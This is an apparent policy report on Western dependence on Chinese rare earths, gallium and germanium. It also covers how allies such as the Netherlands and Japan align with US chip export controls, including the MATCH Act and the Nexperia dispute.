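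By 2018 China supplied about half of Japan's imports of rare earth metals, but by 2024 its share had risen back to 63%, according to TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use* (2025). Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts China's share of Japan's rare earth imports higher, at 80%, perhaps because TrendForce's figure leaves out compounds. Japan had made no progress with heavy rare earths, for which its trade ministry still put its dependence on China at 100% in early 2025.

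Japan's continued dependence is consistent with Gholz and Hughes, because a country can avoid most of the harm from a cut-off and still need the same supplier afterwards. By using less dysprosium, Japanese companies also left fewer customers for anyone who wanted to refine it outside China. In 2010 Japan could buy from traders in countries that China was still supplying, whereas the licence requirements of April 2025 applied to every foreign buyer. Japan's experience is encouraging for a country facing a short cut-off of light rare earths, but much less so for one trying to end its dependence on China for heavy rare earths, as Japanese companies learned when Beijing tightened their supplies again in January 2026.

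### What the new plants make today

Lynas, the largest rare earth producer outside China, made 7,260 tonnes of NdPr in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report (2026). It made another 2,082 tonnes between July and September, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026).

Lynas's output of heavy rare earths is tiny by comparison. Lynas's March-quarter report (2026) gives 8 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium, and Lynas's June-quarter report (2026) gives 19. At the June-quarter rate, Lynas would produce 76 tonnes a year. But Caixin Global (2026) reported in March that Lynas has agreed to reserve 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides for Japan. If the same share applies to dysprosium and terbium, about 19 of those 76 tonnes would be left for all other countries outside China.

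MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, could make a larger difference to American buyers. It plans to produce about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year at a new separation plant, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). MP said the plant could also take material from other suppliers, which it will probably need because MP's own ore contains little of either metal. The company aimed to begin commissioning, the testing stage before normal production, in mid-2026 (MP Materials, 2025).

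| Producer | Output so far | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | 2,082 tonnes of NdPr in July–September 2026; 19 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in April–June 2026; first samarium oxide in March 2026 | Gadolinium from mid-2027; yttrium and more samarium from early 2028; lutetium from April 2028 |
| MP Materials, California | 721 tonnes of NdPr in July–September 2025, then a record | About 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year |
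| Iluka, Australia | First commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium metal, 2026 | A refinery for light and heavy rare earths, 65% complete in October 2026 |
| USA Rare Earth, Oklahoma | First magnet sale in September 2026 | Capacity for 1,200 tonnes of magnets a year from the second quarter of 2027 |
| Gallium plants outside China | About 3,000 kg in Japan and 6,000 kg in Russia, 2025 | Projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea |

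Lynas's dates come from Quartr's *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and may slip. *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget* (Gao, 2026) reports that the company's heavy rare earth expansion there had exceeded its budget by July 2026. Lynas's established business also has interruptions. In the June quarter, poor ore concentrate disrupted processing and NdPr output fell by about a tenth from a year earlier. The Malaysian plant was also due to close for a month of maintenance at the end of 2026.

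Iluka's refinery has a budget of A$1.7–1.8 billion and a large government loan, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026). Iluka has also bought equipment to turn oxides into metal, one of the steps where countries other than China have the least capacity.

The planned Oklahoma capacity, reported in EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026), equals about two months of China's magnet exports to the United States at the July 2025 rate of 619 tonnes a month. With Pentagon backing, MP plans to reach a capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year with a second magnet factory, which it expects to start up in 2028. That would exceed a year of direct imports from China at the same rate, though many more magnets reach the United States inside foreign-made motors and electronics.

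The United States is further from replacing Chinese gallium and germanium. No American plant has produced primary gallium since 1987, and China made about 900,000 kilograms in 2025, a hundred times the combined output of Japan and Russia. The Pentagon has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste, according to Schnebele.

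The United States mines germanium in zinc ore from Alaska, but some of the concentrate goes to Canada for refining. A Tennessee mine that produced similar ore has been shut since November 2023. When it was open, a nearby smelter recovered the germanium only as an intermediate concentrate, which it exported. Tolcin lists Energy Department programmes worth $1 billion for critical minerals, and some of that money could help American plants complete the refining.

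### How a low price closes a mine

Mountain Pass has already failed once since the 2010 crisis. Its previous owner, Molycorp, borrowed heavily to reopen and expand the mine when rare earth prices were high. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015 with debts of about $1.7 billion.

A new mine faces the same danger today. NdPr oxide sold for an average of $124 a kilogram in 2022 but $55 in 2024, according to USGS (2026). Suppose a Chinese refinery spends $45 to produce a kilogram. The IEA finds that, for critical minerals generally, new projects outside the dominant country have operating costs about 50% higher, which would bring a rival's costs to $67.50. At $124, both refineries make a profit. At $55, the Chinese refinery still earns $10 on each kilogram, while its rival loses $12.50 before loan payments. The rival will close once its cash runs out, even if the Chinese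 government did not plan it.

A price floor moves that risk to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP at least $110 a kilogram for its NdPr for ten years, starting that October. When the market price is below $110, the Pentagon pays MP the difference. At the rate of its record quarter, MP would produce about 2,900 tonnes a year. For that amount, the Pentagon would pay roughly $160 million a year at the 2024 price of $55, about $120 million at the 2025 average of $69, and nothing at the 2022 price.

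Beijing could make this price floor more expensive by cutting its own prices, but Chinese producers would lose money too, and MP could keep operating. Banks can also lend to a mine more safely when they know the lowest price it will receive. MP earned an unexpected adjusted profit in its latest quarter (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

Japan has similarly guaranteed Lynas $110 a kilogram for 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year until 2038, according to Everhem's *Japan Is Finally Escaping the Rare Earth Trap* (2026). Lynas will receive at least $550 million a year if it delivers the full amount.

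The American price floor has a large gap, because it covers NdPr but not dysprosium or terbium. Producers of these heavy rare earths hardly need a floor at the moment, since by April 2026 the elements cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. But Chinese export licensing keeps the two prices apart. By December 2025 MOFCOM had begun to issue general licences to selected exporters, as the Geological Survey's Johnston notes. If it issued many more, the European price would fall towards the Chinese one, and a new heavy rare earth refinery could go bankrupt, as Molycorp did.

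The Pentagon also agreed to buy $400 million of MP's preferred shares, which put it in line to become the largest shareholder, and to lend the company $150 million for heavy rare earth separation. A company can build with the money it raises from selling shares and, unlike with a loan, does not have to repay it during a slump.

The Pentagon also guaranteed that, for ten years, every magnet from MP's second factory will have a buyer. Carmakers usually want proof that a plant can meet their specifications before they sign a long contract, but the plant needs contracts to raise the money to build. A government guarantee lets construction start before carmakers commit.

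The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest about $60 billion over the next decade to meet their own demand for magnet rare earths. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023, but have paid out much less. The United States announced in February 2026 that it would invest more than $500 million in the Brazilian state of Goiás, where Japan is pursuing its own rare earth project, according to the Lowy Institute. Private investors were more cautious than governments, and total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

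The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%, or $40 on a $40,000 car. But a carmaker has little reason to pay more than its competitors for the same magnet. The IEA therefore suggests that governments require or reward buying from several countries, which would give the new plants customers as well as subsidies.

### How long gallium would last

If China stopped exporting gallium to every country and no smuggled material got through, companies' stocks would last the United States 2.1 months. Companies held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, and the country used about 19,000 kilograms that year, or 1,583 a month.

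If the United States could buy Japan's entire gallium output of 3,000 kilograms a year, it would get 250 kilograms a month. The monthly gap would fall to 1,333 kilograms, and the stocks would last about two and a half months. This estimate is optimistic because Japanese factories need gallium too.

The result changes a great deal if the government reserves gallium for defence. Nobody publishes the military share of American gallium use, so the table shows results for assumed shares of 10% and 30%.

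| Users supplied | Monthly need | Stocks alone | Stocks plus all of Japan's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,583 kg | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Defence only, at 10% of use | 158 kg | 21 months | No shortage |
| Defence only, at 30% of use | 475 kg | 7 months | 15 months |

If defence accounts for less than about 16% of use, Japan's output alone could supply it indefinitely, but civilian factories would run short. If defence takes 10% and the government sets aside a year's supply for it from company stocks, civilian factories would be left with 1,500 kilograms plus the Japanese output, enough for less than six weeks.

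These figures leave out some things that would help. Recycling would add supply, high prices would lead some buyers to use less, and the government may hold gallium, though it does not publish the amount. But the figures also leave out the gallium in imported wafers and finished devices. Past policy has not always favoured larger reserves. The government's stockpile plan for the 2025 financial year allowed it to sell up to 5,000 kilograms of germanium.

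### Two years or ten

Treasury Secretary Bessent's two-year forecast ends in October 2027, and McGuire forecast one to two years, while Triolo expects constraints to last at least a decade. The three seem to differ partly because they define success differently.

McGuire thinks it would be enough to supply weapons makers and critical infrastructure first. Human Progress puts the American defence industry's rare earth use at less than 0.1% of world demand. If that is roughly right, a few plants could cover most military needs, provided they made the right elements to the right specifications. Lynas already produces three of the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, and if it keeps to its schedule, it will produce all but scandium by April 2028. Supplies for these priority users may therefore arrive a year or so later than the optimists predict, but not a decade later.

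The longer estimates are for supplying all buyers. Carmakers need far more dysprosium and terbium than missile makers do, and Lynas and MP together would make less than 300 tonnes of the two metals a year even if MP reached its full planned output. The IEA expects a shortage of refining and magnet capacity outside China in 2035 even if companies complete every project they have announced.

The forecasts also cover different stages of production and different elements. An oxide plant can open years before anyone nearby can turn its product into metal, so an official who counts refineries will be more hopeful than a manufacturer waiting for magnets. Neodymium will also become available sooner than dysprosium. On present plans, American weapons makers could be fairly secure by about 2028, while carmakers will probably depend on Chinese heavy rare earths into the 2030s unless they redesign their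 motors to use less. Japan's experience suggests that carmakers can greatly reduce their use, though this took Japan years and did not end its dependence on China.

Stockpiles could protect carmakers sooner than new mines can. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a civilian reserve of critical minerals, with a loan of up to $10 billion from the US Export-Import Bank. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together store a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths and magnets for a net operating cost of about $200 million. It compares this with the $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China that depends on these materials, more than $1.5 trillion of it in the United States. The $6.5 trillion is the full value of the cars, aircraft and electronics that a complete cut-off could put at risk, so it greatly overstates what a short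 disruption would cost. But even a thousandth of that amount, $6.5 billion, is more than 30 times the stockpile's estimated net operating cost.

If the United States held a year's stock of dysprosium and terbium, an American carmaker would no longer have to warn the White House within weeks of a Chinese cut-off. But most of it would have to come from China, under licences that the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can refuse. The United States therefore has to build its reserve while China is still willing to sell.

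## Whether allies reduce the pressure or become targets

Allies can strengthen a chip control by cutting off China's other sources of supply. They can also soften retaliation by sharing materials or responding jointly, but that takes separate action. When Japan restricted its chip toolmakers' exports in 2023, it gave Beijing a new reason to retaliate against Japan and did not protect a motor factory in Ohio from a magnet shortage.

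### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

No ally joined the United States when BIS restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A Chinese factory that lost its American supplier could still buy etching machines from Tokyo Electron or lithography machines from ASML. One American official admitted that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

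The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached a deal on export controls in January 2023. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament about new controls on deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, and Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment. Neither country named China, and Japan's requirements applied to every destination. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* suggests that they did this to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Beijing still understood that the controls were aimed at China, and its ambassador in The Hague warned that "China won't just swallow this". However, the licence requirements that China announced for gallium and germanium in July did not single out either country.

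Japan did not enforce its controls until July 2023, and the Netherlands waited until September. Chinese factories used the time to stockpile chipmaking equipment. China imported $5 billion of equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Even then, the Netherlands and Japan did not match all the American rules. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, described three gaps to the Senate in February 2023. The United States barred its engineers from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even with foreign machines, while the Dutch and Japanese rules left their engineers free to do so. Neither ally would restrict specific Chinese chip companies as the American Entity List does. Nor would they restrict goods that China needs to build its own chipmaking tools. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export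 Controls?*, calls the agreement a political success but agrees that the two countries never matched every American control.

The law explains only some of this. The Netherlands and Japan both controlled goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists in 2023, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that neither can. The Dutch used a public security clause in European Union law, and Japan used a foreign trade act from 1949. Restricting named companies is harder because the EU has no equivalent of the Entity List, so its members would have to use sanctions, and Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses.

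Allies also lack a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which can extend American export controls to goods made in foreign factories. When Japan tightened licensing for chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese rules did not apply.

That reach also gives Washington a way to pressure its allies. According to CSIS, BIS claimed authority over some of ASML's lithography machines until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign chipmaking equipment containing even one chip made with American tools, and practically all such equipment does. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt because they had their own controls. South Korea was not, but could gain an exemption by adopting similar controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the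 political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, quotes a former Biden official as saying that the Dutch had agreed to their controls only "under significant duress". Part of the Dutch choice was therefore whether to run the licensing themselves or let BIS do it.

### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used a committee called CoCom to keep listed technology from the Soviet bloc. The agreement was informal, but its decisions applied to all members at once, so the Soviet bloc had no gap like the one in 2023 during which it could stockpile.

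Lind and Mastanduno think allies had better reasons to cooperate during the Cold War. The Soviet Union directly threatened most CoCom members, while China poses no direct threat to the Netherlands. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of members' total trade, but China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can also withhold minerals.

CoCom still had serious disputes. In 1982 the Reagan administration applied American sanctions to European companies to stop them from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. Companies also cheated. Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviets machines that helped make quieter submarine propellers after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

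Lind and Mastanduno conclude that export controls on China will weaken with time, as CoCom's did. They accept that the United States and its close allies dominate the relevant technology, as these countries did in the Cold War. That advantage may last longer than they expect in lithography, because Chinese toolmakers meet only about 1% of China's needs.

### A 150-day deadline

By 2026 the largest gap between American and allied controls was in servicing. American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April to close that gap. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists working closely with allies among its aims, but it would give them 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. If they did not, the Commerce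 Department would have to impose the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. Senator Ricketts, one of the sponsors, says the bill covers every facility run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

The bill gained support in November after the allegations about Jensen Huang. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House's defence bill included all three by 8 December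 and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. If the MATCH Act became law on 31 December and the 150 days started then, they would end on 30 May 2027.

The Dutch government objects most to the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", but said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought European support and announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime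 Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

ASML has a lot to lose in China, where it got 27% of its revenue in 2025 and expects to get about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. But the company can afford the loss more easily than it could a few years ago. Demand for AI chips brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier.

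China's losses are harder to estimate. Some experts quoted in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* think China's advanced chipmaking machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, and chip factories could hire them. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. Lithography machines need new lasers from time to time, and it is unclear from the bill whether ASML's outside suppliers could still deliver them. A Chinese company also makes lasers, but China has no good replacement for the machines.

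The bill could also hurt American buyers even if China did not retaliate. Two of the five companies, CXMT and YMTC, make memory chips, and memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. If the two companies' machines broke down, prices would probably rise further, including for American data centres.

ChinaTalk expects the alliance to survive because, unlike the 1982 sanctions, the bill follows years of negotiation and threatens company profits rather than Europe's energy supply. CSIS is more worried, partly because BIS has lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier agreements. So far the Dutch response looks more like lobbying than the open defiance of 1982. That suggests the United States can probably force allies to close off China's other sources of supply, but allies it has just coerced may be less willing to help when magnets run short.

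### Nexperia and the cost of an American rule

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips, such as transistors, for cars and appliances. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

The Dutch economy ministry took control of Nexperia one day after this became clear, according to Bits&Chips. It used a 1952 law that no government had used before. The minister, Vincent Karremans, feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. CSIS thinks American pressure was part of the reason, and the timing supports that. But the ministry also had its own concerns, and Nexperia had been asking for help in establishing itself as a Dutch company since late 2023.

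China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips. According to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, about 70% of them are made in Europe, but the company sends them to China for packaging, which encloses a bare chip in a case with metal contacts. A transistor made in Hamburg could therefore get stuck in China on its way to a German carmaker. European production lines stopped for several weeks.

The shortage reached North America through the same parts suppliers. An electronic control unit for a car may use a Nexperia transistor costing a few cents. Without it, the supplier can't finish the unit, and the carmaker can't finish the car. Honda had to shut plants in Mexico, which build cars for American customers. Carmakers could look for other transistors, but they usually have to test a new part before using it.

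Deliveries resumed after Karremans suspended the intervention in November, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports. The White House had also gotten China to promise at Busan to restart trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants. But China did not get everything it wanted, since a Dutch court ordered an investigation of Nexperia in February 2026 and kept its Chinese chief executive suspended, according to AP.

Washington did help the Netherlands over Nexperia, but through a bilateral deal with China. Since 2023, a European Union law has allowed the bloc to answer economic coercion of a member with tariffs and other restrictions, but the EU did not use it. The Netherlands had also gone through weeks of disruption partly because of an American rule that Washington set aside at Busan, about a month after issuing it.

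### The restrictions on Japan

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban arose from a dispute about Taiwan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said in November that a Chinese attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japan to use force.

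In the first two months, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and rare earth shipments by 78%, according to CSIS. Military users are too small a part of Japan's demand to explain a fall that large. Chinese officials were probably also delaying civilian licences, or exporters were avoiding Japanese customers to be safe.

The harm could reach American buyers because Japanese companies turn Chinese rare earths and other metals into materials that American carmakers, weapons makers and chip factories use. Suppose a Japanese magnet maker uses 100 kilograms of dysprosium a month and has 200 kilograms in stock. If its deliveries fall by 78%, to 22 kilograms a month, it must take the other 78 from stock, which lasts about two and a half months. If the Ohio motor factory buys its magnets from that company and holds a month's supply, it would run short about a month later. CSIS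 forecast that it was "only a matter of time" before a lasting disruption significantly affected American supply chains.

Allies would also find it hard to share their supplies with the United States. China's restrictions on Japan, like its December 2024 ban on sales to the United States, apply to people in third countries who pass Chinese goods along. Lind and Mastanduno report that Beijing has also threatened to cut off South Korea's supply of Chinese rare earths if it sends American military contractors equipment containing them.

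China acted against the Netherlands because the Dutch government took over a Chinese-owned company, and against Japan over Taiwan, not because either country had adopted a chip control. The two cases are good evidence that China can hurt allies one at a time, but weaker evidence that it would do so if they joined the next American chip control. Allies can also be hurt by disputes they stay out of. The Egmont Institute points out that China's rare earth licensing requirements hurt European companies in spring 2025, although Europe had no part in the tariff fight that led to them.

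### What the joint schemes promise

Allies could share the cost of stockpiles, purchase deals and price floors. A promise of collective countermeasures might also deter China from cutting off supplies to one country, because China would then face several opponents. The main schemes of 2025 and early 2026 concentrate on investment.

| Scheme | What governments agreed to do | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
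| US–Australia framework, October 2025 | Each aims to provide at least $1 billion for mineral projects within six months | Price floors; how to divide supplies in a shortage |
| US–Japan framework, October 2025 | Finance selected projects within six months | Whether to coordinate stockpiles |
| G7 minerals production alliance, October 2025 | Support investment and purchase deals for particular projects | Any general duty to buy or share |
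| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Coordinate chip and AI supply chains | Amounts, deadlines and penalties |
| American proposal for a minerals trade bloc, February 2026 | Nothing yet; the United States proposed price floors backed by tariffs | Membership and prices |

The Australian and Japanese frameworks are the most specific and set deadlines for financing, but neither is legally binding. The G7 alliance led to contracts for individual mines and plants, which are firmer commitments. Pax Silica is a declaration. None of these schemes requires a member to release minerals to another member or retaliate on that member's behalf.

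The firmest promises so far are contracts between one government and one company, such as the Pentagon's price floor for MP Materials. These contracts can make allies compete for the same supplies. If China cut off supplies to both the United States and Japan, Washington would have to ask Tokyo to give up heavy rare earths that Lynas has reserved for Japanese buyers.

A countermeasures agreement would be harder to reach than a shared stockpile. Suppose China cuts off magnets to Japan, and the Netherlands has promised to respond by stopping ASML's servicing in China. The Dutch would lose sales over a dispute they had no part in, and might then lose their own supply of magnets, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt their promise. A stockpile is more credible because the members pay for it before a crisis begins.

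### Allies left "holding the bag"

Washington's bargaining over its export controls may have made allies more reluctant to match them, but it can't be the original cause, because allies were already reluctant before the bargaining began. CSIS warns that allies who match an American control fear being left "holding the bag" if Washington then trades its own away, and the Nexperia dispute is the best evidence for this. But the Netherlands and Japan left gaps in their own controls in 2023, two years before the United States traded away controls on chip-design software and the H20 for rare earths. In 2026 the Dutch complained mainly about sovereignty and ASML's sales.

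Some allies joined American efforts anyway. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list in June 2025, although it acted before the results of that month's trade talks were clear. A year later, the Netherlands and the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, long after the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule and allowed H200 sales to China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed it on a trip to Washington whose main purpose was to argue against the MATCH Act. The Dutch cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress to leave ASML alone. The Netherlands therefore gave up little by signing and might have spared ASML large losses. A better test of Dutch support would be whether the government voluntarily stopped ASML from servicing Chinese factories.

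The MATCH Act would address part of the CSIS complaint. A president could no longer drop the equipment controls in a trade deal, so allies would have less reason to fear that Washington would abandon them. ChinaTalk adds that Beijing would gain less by retaliating, because American negotiators could say that only Congress could change the law. Treasury Secretary Bessent has praised another China law for this reason, saying he was "happy to refer things to the Hill". But the president could still enforce the law weakly, and China might retaliate to encourage weak enforcement. China could also pressure the Netherlands or Japan, whose governments would still be deciding how strictly to apply their own controls.
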